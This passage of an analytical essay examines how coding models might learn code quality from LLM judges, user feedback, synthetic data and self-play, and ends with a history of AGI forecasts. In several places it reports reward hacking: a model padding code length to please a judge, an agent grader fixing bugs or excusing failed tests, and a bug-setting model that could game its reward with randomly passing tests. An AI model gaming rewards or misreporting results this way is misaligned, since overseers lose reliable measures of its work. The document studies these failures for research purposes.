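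This is the best evidence so far that a coding model can learn something about quality from a judge, but it is weaker than it looks. The comparison model was deteriorating by step 28, and its DeepSWE score had fallen from 58.5 per cent at step 20. Opus 5 also applied the same five criteria that the grader had used in training. Dong and colleagues report no review by people, so the result shows that the model learned to satisfy the rubric as two language models interpret it, but not whether a maintainer would agree with them.

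A judge that only reads a model's work can reward the wrong thing. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's models, trained a model to build web pages using judges that looked at the source code and at screenshots. The model learned to write longer and longer code because length raised its scores. A judge that watched recordings of a program clicking through the finished page avoided this problem and led to better pages. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) takes a simpler precaution when it trains a model to answer questions about code. Its reward gives clarity less weight than correctness, so a fluent wrong answer gets little reward.

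### How often judges agree with developers

In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), Mittal, Shar and colleagues tested 13 judges against choices that developers had made in practice between two AI outputs. The table gives the best judge's agreement with these choices, leaving out cases where a judge changed its verdict when the two outputs swapped places. It also shows how often a majority of human annotators agreed with the developer, on 30 examples of each kind.

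| Task | Best judge | Human majority | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing code | 68% | 83% | 50% |
| Editing code on request | 56% | 67% | 50% |
| Answering in chat | 67% | 70% | 50% |

The order of the outputs often changed the verdict. When the researchers included those cases, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on code completion fell from 68 to 56 per cent. In chat, judges preferred longer explanations and developers preferred shorter ones. In code completion, judges gave too much weight to whether the code worked and too little to whether it was clear. Mittal and colleagues suggest that clarity may depend on things like team conventions, which a developer knows but the judge can't see.

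The judges in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Choosing an autocompletion in a hurry also differs from deciding what to maintain for years. But special training didn't reliably help these judges, and it helped little in *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025), which describes a code-review tool at Meta. There, a judge trained on developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on automated reviews correctly predicted 62 per cent of 200 further votes, while an ordinary Llama model predicted 56 per cent. With so few votes, the difference could easily be luck.

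A familiar problem is that feedback can reward length. Kadam cites research on training with human feedback in which most of the improvement in reward came from longer responses. AI judges also tend to favour outputs from their own family of models, according to *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026). Training a model with a related judge may therefore strengthen habits the two already share.

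Judges do much better on narrow questions with clear evidence. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge decided whether a reported security fault matched what was known about a real vulnerability. It agreed with two security researchers in 48 of 50 cases, and the researchers agreed with each other in all 50. People agree less about style. When they rated summaries of code in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), their agreement was 0.69 to 0.81 on content but only 0.57 to 0.58 on conciseness, where 1 is perfect agreement. These results favour rubrics like FrontierCode's, which divide a general question about quality into specific ones.

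Even with a detailed rubric, a judge can be good on average but unreliable about individual outputs. The Qwen Team used checklists with about 26 items to grade web pages from eight models on 671 tasks. The resulting ranking was close to the human one, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but on individual pairs of pages the judges agreed with people only 34 to 41 per cent of the time. This is below 50 per cent, so ties probably account for some of the disagreement. Random errors on single pages largely cancel out over hundreds of tasks, so the judges can rank the eight models without reliably choosing the better of two pages.

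The team also had an agent grade whole programs and compared its grades with hidden test results. The agent sometimes fixed bugs before grading the code, or made excuses for failed tests. Better instructions raised the correlation between grades and test results from 0.49 to 0.60, but even more detailed instructions lowered it to 0.54.

### How accurate a judge has to be

A correlation like this determines how much a judge can improve code. Suppose that, across a model's attempts at a task, the judge's score and the true quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ. This means roughly that each follows a bell curve and they rise together in a straight line, with some scatter. With best-of-n, the developer keeps the highest-scoring of n attempts.

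On average, that score is m(n) standard deviations above the model's average score, where m(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a standard bell curve. But the winner usually owes part of its score to the judge's errors. Its true quality is therefore only

ρ × m(n)

standard deviations above the model's average, again on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, express the same relation in terms of noise. If the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, quality accounts for a share ρ² of the variance in scores. With equal amounts of quality and noise, ρ² is 0.5 and ρ is 0.71, so the best of 16 attempts by score is 0.71 × 1.77 = 1.25 standard deviations above average.

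Suppose that expert code is 1.5 standard deviations above the model's average in quality. About one in fifteen of the model's attempts is then at least as good as the expert's, and the hard part is finding it.

| Attempts (n) | m(n) | Quality reached when ρ = 0.5 | ρ needed to reach experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | impossible |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 0.64 |
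| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.46 |

With four attempts, even a perfect judge can't pick code that reaches expert level on average, because good enough attempts are too rare. With 16 attempts, the correlation between the judge's scores and actual quality must be at least 0.85. More attempts lower this requirement slowly, to 0.5 with about 450 attempts and 0.3 with around two million.

To compare this with the studies of agreement, we can convert a correlation ρ into the chance that a judge picks the better of two random attempts, which is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. A correlation of 0.85 gives 82 per cent. The best judges' 68 per cent on code completion implies a correlation of about 0.54, and their 56 per cent on edits implies about 0.19. Choosing among 16 attempts, such judges would raise quality by 0.95 standard deviations on code completion and 0.34 on edits, well short of the 1.5 that a correlation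 of 0.85 would give.

These conversions are rough. Developers' choices are a noisy measure of quality, so the judges may correlate better with true quality than with those choices. Themis's 87.6 per cent would imply a correlation of about 0.92, but that is probably too high, because a program before and after a deliberate clean-up probably differs more clearly than two attempts by one model. The figure of 1.5 standard deviations is also an assumption. If experts were only one standard deviation above the model's average, a correlation of 0.57 would be enough with 16 attempts.

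### Training against the same judge

Best-of-n doesn't change the model, but training can shift its average. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the model learns to produce attempts exactly like those the judge selected from groups of 16. Its new average is 0.88 standard deviations above the original. Each new attempt is like the best of 16 old ones, so if the judge selects the best of 16 new attempts, the result is like the best of 256 old ones. A second round of training therefore raises the average to 1.41 standard deviations above the original, and a third, equivalent to choosing from 4,096 attempts, raises it to 1.81.

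So a mediocre judge could in principle take a model past experts in three rounds, with only 16 attempts per task in each. But this assumes that an attempt is as trustworthy an example as any other even when only one in 4,096 would score as high. The assumption of a joint normal distribution tends to fail at such extreme scores.

Gao and colleagues measured this with text responses to instructions. Asking people for enough judgements would have cost too much, so a large reward model provided the "true" quality scores. Smaller reward models learned from its verdicts, and the researchers selected or trained responses to score well on the smaller models. As this pressure increased, true quality first rose and then fell, even though the smaller models' scores kept rising. For best-of-n, the average gain in true quality followed

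R = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of a standard measure of how much the selected responses differ from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, quality peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to selecting from about 1,400 attempts, and beyond that more attempts lower quality. For reinforcement learning, the curve has a slightly different formula but also rises and then falls.

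Gao and colleagues think quality fell mainly because selection moves responses away from the kind the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the model learns to reward length, and keeps doing so when answers are already too long. Random noise alone couldn't have caused the fall, because quality would then have kept rising with the score, only more slowly.

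A similar thing could happen with code. Suppose a judge learned from projects in which careful programmers checked their inputs, so it prefers the second of these functions:

```python
def total(prices):
    return sum(prices)

def total(prices):
    return sum(p for p in prices if p is not None)
```

The second function doesn't crash when a price is missing. This is useful in a rough estimate but harmful on an invoice, where the customer would pay too little and nobody would notice. If a model learns to add such checks everywhere, they stop being a sign of care, and a judge that still prefers them could even favour the worse of the model's new attempts. CodeThread found that changes to input checks and error handling were the best predictor of trouble in later work, so a judge with this preference could plausibly make code harder to maintain.

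Larger reward models were harder to exploit in the 2022 experiments, and more comparisons helped once there were at least about 2,000. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much more data can help and derives a limit on the gain. The limit is roughly proportional to the square root of either how far the model may move from its starting point or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. In the paper's experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, this relationship explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

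A logarithm grows slowly, so increasing the number of comparisons from 120,000 to 1.2 million would raise the limit by only about 9 per cent, if every comparison were equally relevant to each new task. This makes a single large purchase of maintainers' comparisons less attractive than it seemed. It may be better to buy them in stages and have maintainers compare the model's newest code each time, because those comparisons can reveal the habits the model has learned to exploit. Gao and colleagues calculate that fresh judgements would reduce the later fall in quality but wouldn't remove the part of the shortfall due to ordinary noise.

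The problem remains without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds similar curves when a model trains directly on comparisons. It also finds that correcting for length doesn't help and may make the problem worse.

All three of these studies used models, not people, to measure true quality, and none focused on code, so it isn't known how soon maintainability would start to decline. In the MiMo experiment, the model still did well on tests after 52 steps, probably in part because the grader could only move credit between patches that passed. That restriction protects functional correctness but not maintainability.

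### What users accept

Companies that sell coding agents also have a huge supply of human judgements in their product logs, which record whether users keep, edit or revert the agent's code, or ask again. Users know things about their project that a hired reviewer doesn't, and their feedback is free.

The Qwen Team trained a model on 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at the company used a coding assistant in their daily work. A language model read each of the engineers' replies and labelled it as positive, negative or neutral. "No, revert it" is a clear rejection, and an engineer who repeats a request in other words has probably rejected the first answer too. After the first message in each session, 3.5 per cent of replies were positive, 20 per cent negative and 76.6 per cent neutral.

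Training on these labels made the model more likely to produce the kind of work users approved of and less likely to produce the kind they rejected. It solved 28.1 per cent of the tasks on the company's internal software benchmark, compared with 14.8 per cent for a model trained to imitate all the sessions. On SWE-bench Verified, the two models solved 59.8 and 54.2 per cent. A model trained to imitate the sessions with the rejected work left out did worse than the one that imitated everything, perhaps because even a failed answer contains a lot of useful code.

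So feedback from users can improve a coding model, but these benchmarks mostly measure whether the code works. The reasons for rejection suggest that users also commented mostly on whether it worked. In 56.6 per cent of cases the agent had made a mistake in carrying out the request, and in 21.1 per cent it had misunderstood the request. An engineer who doesn't notice that `total` silently skips missing prices will go on to the next task, and the log will contain no objection.

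Acceptance also depends on the user. A beginner may accept anything that runs, while an expert may accept a poor draft because she plans to rewrite it. Logs of what happens to the code over the following weeks would provide more information, but they would be as hard to interpret as the studies of churn.

### Rewarding code that is easy to extend

How easily someone can make the next change is much closer to what maintainability means. To turn CodeThread's method into a reward, a developer could have an agent make a later change on top of each new patch, then reward the patches on which the agent succeeds or uses the fewest tokens. The later change could come from the project's history, so nobody would have to wait for it.

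Such a reward could even cover decisions about a project's future needs. If a project added a second payment provider a year later, patches that had left room for one would score higher. Over thousands of projects, a model might learn how often this kind of preparation is worth the effort. According to premise 3, that kind of record is missing. Themis uses a crude version of this idea by keeping only commits that projects didn't revert.

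The main difficulty is noise. Suppose that an agent completes the next change 50 per cent of the time with an average patch, and that this success rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between patches. The result of a single attempt then has a correlation of only 0.1 with how easy the patch is to extend. With 16 attempts per patch the correlation rises to 0.37, and reaching 0.85 takes about 260 attempts. Ranking 16 patches that accurately would take more than 4,000 agent runs for a single task. Training can average out some of the noise across tasks, so it may not need such accurate rankings, but it would still take far more compute than running a few tests.

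It is also hard to tell which decision led to a later success or failure. A patch may contain a dozen choices, and a failure could come from any of them or from a mistake by the second agent. Using a project's real history adds luck, because a sensible design can look bad if the company unexpectedly changes its plans. And if an agent makes all the later changes, the reward favours code that suits agents, which may differ from code that suits human reviewers.

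### When the code is better than the judge could write

People and models can often recognise a better solution than they could have produced. The calculation with ρ reflects this, because it depends only on how well the judge ranks the attempts, not on how well the judge programs.

Experiments with reward models partly support this. Gao and colleagues improved a model with 1.2 billion parameters using much smaller reward models, until the decline set in. Aouad and colleagues used reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters to select responses from a model with 4 billion. But both sets of reward models were trained on the verdicts of a much larger one, so these experiments don't show that a judge can succeed without a better source of judgement.

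The larger MiMo model is a more direct example, because its grader was a version of itself from before reinforcement learning. The trained model solved 71.9 per cent of DeepSWE's tasks. But Dong and colleagues don't report training the same model without the grader, so it isn't clear how much the grader contributed.

The Qwen Team is more pessimistic. It argues that for coding agents, checking a solution is becoming harder than producing one, and that no fixed judge can stay useful as the model it trains improves, so the judge has to improve too.

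The faults a fixed judge can't detect limit how much it can improve a model. Suppose half of the variance in code quality comes from faults the judge can detect, such as duplicated helper functions, and half from things it can't, such as how well a design will suit next year's product. The correlation between the judge's scores and actual quality starts at 0.71. As training removes the detectable faults, the model's attempts differ mostly in ways the judge can't detect, so the correlation falls towards zero and progress stops.

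The code could still be better than an expert's by then, because experts also leave visible faults when they are tired or in a hurry. A judge that checks whether each bug also appears elsewhere in the code could help a model be more thorough than experts, even if neither the judge nor the model has better taste. This might be enough for everyday patches, where many of the failures on FrontierCode seem to come from overlooking things. It would help much less with designing a large system, where more of an expert's advantage lies in judging what the system will need later.

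## Synthetic data and self-play

Developers who can't get enough examples from people can use models and programs to generate more. According to premise 5, this synthetic data contains no judgement beyond that of its generator and filter. How much a model can learn from this data depends on which part of it is synthetic.

A training example for a coding model has up to three parts: a task, a solution and a verdict on the solution. In the Django case, people supplied the task in a bug report, the solutions in several patches and the verdicts in a review thread. A company could instead have a program plant a thousand new bugs in Django, have a model try to fix them, and use Django's existing tests to check which fixes work. The tasks and solutions would be synthetic, but the verdicts would still come from tests that people wrote. Tornhill's question about synthetic data, "from what and whom?",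 is hardest to answer for verdicts.

### Filtering a model's own solutions

The simplest method is expert iteration:

1. A model writes many solutions to each of a set of tasks.
2. A check, such as a test suite, discards those that fail.
3. Developers fine-tune the model on the rest.
4. The improved model repeats the process, and can now solve some tasks that were too hard before.

A model can learn to program from its own solutions, without any human-written code. *Towards Self-Improving Language Models for Code Generation* applies this method to small models whose parameters are random at first. A search guided by the model finds solutions to programming problems, the model learns from them, and the search becomes efficient enough to solve harder problems.

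Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions, of which 200 are good, and a filter keeps 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. That leaves 180 good and 80 bad solutions, so the good share rises from 20 to 69 per cent. If the model learns to write good and bad solutions in these proportions, applying the same filter to its new solutions raises the share to 95 per cent. Each pass multiplies the ratio of good to bad by 90 / 10 = 9, from 1:4 to 9:4 and then 81:4.

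A filter that kept 26 per cent of solutions regardless of quality would also pass 260, but only 52 of them would be good, so the share of good solutions would stay at 20 per cent. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) prove the general result that if a filter is equally likely to accept anything a model writes for a given task, training on the accepted solutions is the same as training without a filter.

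A test suite can filter a given set of solutions well for correctness while doing almost nothing to select for good design, unless clean code passes more often.

The figure of 95 per cent after two passes also depends on the filter making its mistakes at random, but tests usually miss the same faults every time. Suppose the 80 bad solutions got through because they share a fault that no test checks for. After the model learns from the 260 survivors, about 308 of its next 1,000 solutions have that fault, and all of them pass. The filter keeps 623 of the 692 good ones, so good solutions make up 623 / 931 = 67 per cent of those that pass. This is no better than the 69 per cent after the first round, and a third round would not improve it.

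A generator can also have judgement that it doesn't normally use. Jain describes a way to clean up training data in which a model rewrites existing programs and keeps a rewrite only if it passes the original tests. Training on 15 per cent of the cleaned programs worked as well as training on the full dataset. The tests only check the programs' behaviour, and the model decides what counts as cleaner. This is consistent with premise 5, but the method could still improve the code people get, since models in the SlopCodeBench experiments wrote much tidier code when asked to.

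### Repeated training on generated code

With a useless filter, the share of good solutions stays at 20 per cent only if each new model imitates the previous one perfectly. In practice, copying loses some solutions. Suppose one in a thousand database fixes in a collection uses `Exists()`, and a new model is trained on a random sample of 1,000 fixes. There is a 37 per cent chance that the sample contains no `Exists()`. In that case, if the next model is trained only on this one's output, its training data probably won't contain the fix either.

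*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) made this problem widely known as "model collapse". When each model trains on the output of the one before, errors build up, rare cases disappear and the models drift away from the original data. Losing rare cases would be bad for contextual decisions, because the right choice for a particular project may be unusual.

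The main reply is that developers can keep the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained a series of small language models on simple short stories. Each model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original one. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models' prediction error rose from one generation to the next. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, the error stayed the same or fell. The size of the collection doesn't explain the difference, because the error still rose, though more slowly, when larger collections contained only synthetic stories.

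For linear models, which can be analysed exactly, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove that the error stays bounded if data accumulates across generations. Generation *i* then adds only about 1/*i*² as much error as the first, so the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first generation's error. If each generation's data replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, and the total grows in proportion to the number of generations.

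*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting synthetic data with a verifier also prevents collapse. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that later analyses found the severity of collapse to depend on strong assumptions. AI companies still have the code that people wrote before coding agents existed, so severe collapse looks avoidable. But keeping old data only stops a model from getting worse, and to get better than its data, the model needs a filter or some other source of information.

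Song and colleagues tested repeated training on code. They started with four open models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, and in each of five rounds the model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selection. All four models ended below their starting point on both main benchmarks, whichever filter the researchers used. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which measure only how often its programs pass tests:

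| | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 58.2% |
| After five rounds, no filter | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| After five rounds, only programs that compile | 9.8% | 12.7% |
| After five rounds, only programs the model rated highly | 12.2% | 7.1% |

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training of this kind requires checks from outside the model. Their clearest case of failure gives this some support, because a model's ratings of its own programs rose as the programs got worse. But filtering by the model's own ratings gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. The outside filters were also very weak. They checked whether Python could compile a program, or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive, and none of them ran tests. On Qwen in the last round, the compile check raised the share of selected programs that ran properly from 33 to 90 per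 cent, but a program can run properly and still do the wrong thing. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about training with good filters.

### Planting bugs in real projects

Expert iteration needs a large supply of tasks with tests. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, produce them by breaking software that already works:

1. An agent installs a popular Python project and runs its tests. The researchers keep the project if more than 80 per cent of them pass.
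2. Models and programs create possible bugs. A model may rewrite a function from its description, put a deliberate mistake in one or undo an old pull request. A program may make random edits, such as removing a condition, or combine several bugs.
3. The tests run again, and a bug becomes a task only if it breaks at least one test that used to pass.
4. A model writes a bug report from the faulty change, a failing test and the test output.

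SWE-smith produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories for $1,360 and around 20 hours of one researcher's time. Maintainers spent more than twice that long on each FrontierCode task. SWE-smith takes far less work per task because it reuses the projects' existing tests, so nobody has to decide what a good patch looks like.

To get solutions, Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 8,686 of the tasks, some several times. It succeeded in 36 per cent of its attempts. They then fine-tuned a Qwen model on 5,016 successful sessions, using at most three per task because too many sessions on easy tasks made the model worse. The Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 7 to 40.2 per cent. Claude scored 58.2 per cent with the same agent software, so most of the improvement may have come from imitating a stronger model.

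The synthetic tasks seem to be nearly as useful as real ones. A smaller model scored 9.2 per cent after training on undone pull requests, 8.8 per cent after training on rewritten functions and 8.6 per cent after training on random edits, with the differences within the margin of error. Training on deliberate mistakes led to a lower score of 5.7 per cent. Replacing the original issue texts with model-written reports made little difference (7.7 compared with 7.8 per cent).

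However, *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) got slightly worse results from training a model on SWE-smith than from training the same model on SWE-Gym, a much smaller set of about 2,400 real issues. It infers that purely synthetic data has diminishing returns. Yet Jain reports that R2E-Gym, which pairs tests with synthetic issue descriptions, beat SWE-Gym by 13.8 points with models of the same size. The first comparison looks better controlled, though the paper behind it also presents a competing collection of real tasks. All of these comparisons measure how many issues a model resolves, so they don't show how synthetic tasks affect the design of its code.

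### A model that sets its own problems

In self-play, a model learns by setting problems for itself, so it needs neither a teacher nor a fixed list of tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model plays two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. As the solver, it works out a missing piece: the output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits several examples. If the program doubles a number and adds 1, the solver might have to find an input that gives 9. Python then checks the answer.

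The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always fails. A problem the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. This pushes the proposer towards problems that are hard but possible. However, leaving the proposer untrained lowered the overall average by only 1.4 points.

Python can teach a model a lot about how programs behave, but not much about how people build software. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, point out that a person who could interact only with Python would never learn what real codebases contain. Their own method, Self-play SWE-RL, gives the model real repositories:

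1. The model explores a repository, finds out how to run its tests, and breaks the program by removing code or undoing past changes.
2. It deletes or weakens some of the tests that would reveal the bug.
3. A program checks that tests which used to pass now fail, and that every changed file contributes to the bug.
4. The same model, in a new session, receives the broken code and the missing tests. It has to make all the tests pass.
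5. If it fails, its faulty repair can become another bug to fix.

The table compares the three methods, none of which used anything beyond correct answers and passing tests to measure its main results.

| Method | Starting model | Training data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Claude's solutions to planted bugs | 33.4 points on SWE-bench Verified |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Python puzzles from the model itself | 5.0 points on three coding benchmarks, 15.2 on six in mathematics |
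| Self-play SWE-RL | Code World Model 32B, before reinforcement learning | Bugs the model planted in real repositories | 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro |

Self-play SWE-RL also did better than ordinary reinforcement learning that used human issue reports and tests from the same repositories. So a model can learn to pass tests at least as well from its own tasks as from tasks made by people. Wei and colleagues attribute the improvement purely to learning to write code that passes tests, since the training contains no written issue reports.

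Self-play still draws on human work, however. When the researchers just asked the model to plant bugs, it made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. The best results came from having the model both remove large amounts of code and undo earlier changes from the project's history. Programmers had thought those earlier changes worth making, so the tasks created by undoing them drew on the programmers' judgement.

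### Why Go is different

AlphaZero reached superhuman level in Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. It started with only the rules, which contain no advice on how to play well.

This greatly weakens premise 5, though the premise still holds if we read what a filter "has" generously. Neither a beginner nor the rules of Go seem to have any judgement to pass on, but the rules determine who has won every finished game, and an opening move affects who wins two hundred moves later. By playing millions of games, a system can work out which early moves tend to lead to victory. A system can therefore learn superhuman judgement from a very simple filter if the consequences of each decision eventually affect what the filter accepts.

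Running a program also produces information that the model didn't have, such as whether a patch works on PostgreSQL. Tests can determine whether code works, much as the rules of Go determine who won, but they can't determine whether a design suits its project. In the methods above, the task ends as soon as the tests pass, so the reward doesn't reflect problems that a design causes later.

Wei and colleagues also point out that a Go player can win only by beating the opponent, whereas the bug-setter in their method does best when the solver occasionally succeeds. With eight attempts per bug, the bug-setter's reward is 0.775 if one succeeds, 0.1 if four do, and −0.8 if none or all do. Its best target is a solver success rate of about 20 per cent.

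The setter could reach that target without giving the solver anything useful to learn. It could write a test that passes at random one time in five. If it couldn't change the tests, it could hide a random fault in code too tangled for the solver to understand. Or it could set only longer and longer versions of one kind of problem, such as multiplying large numbers. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend basing the problems on many real repositories and stopping self-play before the setter discovers such tricks. In Go, more self-play is useful as long as the players keep improving, but here it could eventually stop the solver from learning.

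### Simulating the life of a project

Developers could make training on software more like training on the game of Go by rewarding code that agents can easily extend in simulated projects. One model would invent a product and a list of later changes, such as a new file format or a second payment provider. The coding model would write the first version without seeing the list. Agents would then make the changes one by one, and tests would check the results.

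None of the methods above goes this far. Self-play SWE-RL uses real project histories to create bugs, but the solver has only one task in each repository. SlopCodeBench's problems have successive stages, but it is meant to test agents rather than train them.

Real records seldom show what would have happened if a project had chosen differently, but a simulation can. Developers can return to the same point, try another design and apply the same later changes. This would take many runs, but it would create comparisons that don't exist in any repository, which weakens premise 3 as well as premise 5.

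A model could learn to handle tasks like the logging task from FrontierCode this way, if some simulated projects later sent their warnings to a file. No maintainer would have to explain why the whole message should go through one function.

Decisions about a product's future are harder. Suppose that preparing a program for a second currency takes one month and saves three months if the currency is added later. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of needing the currency is above one in three. A simulation can estimate both times, at least for work done by agents, but its generator sets the chance of needing the currency. If half of the simulated companies expand abroad but only one in ten real companies does, the model learns to spend a month on preparation that saves an average of 0.3 months.

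To correct this, developers could count how often real projects needed each kind of change and build those rates into the simulation. This still requires human records, but counting is much easier than collecting expert verdicts because nobody has to judge whether each decision was good. The rates would be rough, and public projects may differ from private ones. Still, a model trained in the simulation might learn better habits than an engineer who remembers three projects.

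Simulated users could teach a model to look for missing facts. In the payment example, one user might know how the company's provider treats repeated order numbers, but mention it only if the model asks. If the model guesses wrong, the simulated company charges a customer twice or loses a sale, and a test fails. The simulation contains both the fact and its consequences, so the test results don't depend on anyone's taste. After training on enough variations, the model might learn to find out how a provider treats repeats before it writes the code.

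It is less clear that this would carry over to real users. The model that writes SWE-smith's bug reports sees the faulty change and is told to include code that reproduces the bug. A real customer may write only that "the invoice is wrong". Wei and colleagues also doubt that models can learn to communicate well with people by playing among themselves. They cite the Ultimatum game, in which one player offers to share some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Two purely self-interested players would learn to accept any positive offer, but people often refuse one they consider unfair. Models that train with simulated customers could similarly misjudge how real customers behave.

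Simulated reviewers are the weakest part of the idea. A reviewer can call a design confusing without anything else in the simulation confirming it, so the reviewer is in effect an LLM judge, with the same weaknesses. Developers could give each reviewer different preferences and reward the model for following them. That could usefully teach the model to read a project's guidelines and adapt to them. But it wouldn't teach the model what real maintainers prefer on matters their guidelines don't cover.

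Other contextual decisions depend on a fact about a particular company, such as a promise its sales team made to a customer last week. Developers can use simulations with invented promises to train a model to request this kind of information, but the simulations can't contain the real promise, so someone at the company still has to provide it.

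## The record of forecasts about general AI and automated programming

The record only partly supports Tornhill's other reason for doubt, which is that for most of the last fifty years people have expected artificial general intelligence within a few years. Researchers made their boldest forecasts more than fifty years ago, later forecasters often named dates decades away, and some recent forecasts, including one about writing code, underestimated the speed of progress.

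### Forecasts from 1955 to 1992

The field of AI took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for ten people and two months to study how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems, which was optimistic, but they didn't predict when human-level AI would arrive. They also thought the main obstacle was writing good enough programs, rather than the limits of the computers. This may have been the bigger mistake, because today's models need vastly more computing power than any machine of 1955 could supply.

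Forecasts with specific dates followed within a few years. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of the early ones to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He repeated this in print with Allen Newell in 1958, according to *Philosophy of Computer Science*, a set of course pages from the University at Buffalo. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for a superhuman machine to about 1994. Marvin Minsky, who had helped write the Dartmouth proposal, said in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

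Two of the most famous quotations are weaker evidence than they look. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". But he also expected people to keep an economic advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so it is unclear how general a machine he had in mind. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained many other errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing.

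These forecasters also weren't typical of their field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent correctly expected it to take more than 50.

Tornhill's fifty years begin in about 1976, just after this period of optimism. Muehlhauser's impression is that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists to narrow problems. The main collection of published forecasts has only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992.

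Japan's Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992, looks like an exception. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, quotes one of its leaders as promising systems with intelligence "greatly improved to match that of a human being". Gaines also explains that the plan needed some form of automatic programming because manufacturers would soon be making more chips than businesses could use. They therefore had to sell computers to consumers, and there would never be enough professional programmers to adapt the machines to their owners.

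Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). A June 1992 *New York Times* story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, says that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) put its economic impact up to then at "probably close to zero", but also thought that the public had mistaken a long-term vision for the project's final targets. The project failed, though perhaps more as an industrial plan than as a forecast about general AI.

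### What a collection of forecasts can show

In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the common suspicion that AI is always about twenty years away. Their database contained 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range.

Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away according to 21 of the expert predictions (34 per cent) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39 per cent). Predictions often differed by fifty years. Fifteen had already failed, and these had a similar spread to the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. They found no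 support for the suspicion that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explained in 2016 that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, and both researchers accepted this. They had read one column as showing whether each person was an expert, but it recorded how the person had reached the prediction, with appeal to expert authority as one of the options. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and several others were in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again and found that 27 per cent of those by AI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54 per cent for people working specifically on general AI and 47 per cent for futurists. The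 samples are small, but ordinary researchers seem less inclined to predict "about twenty years".

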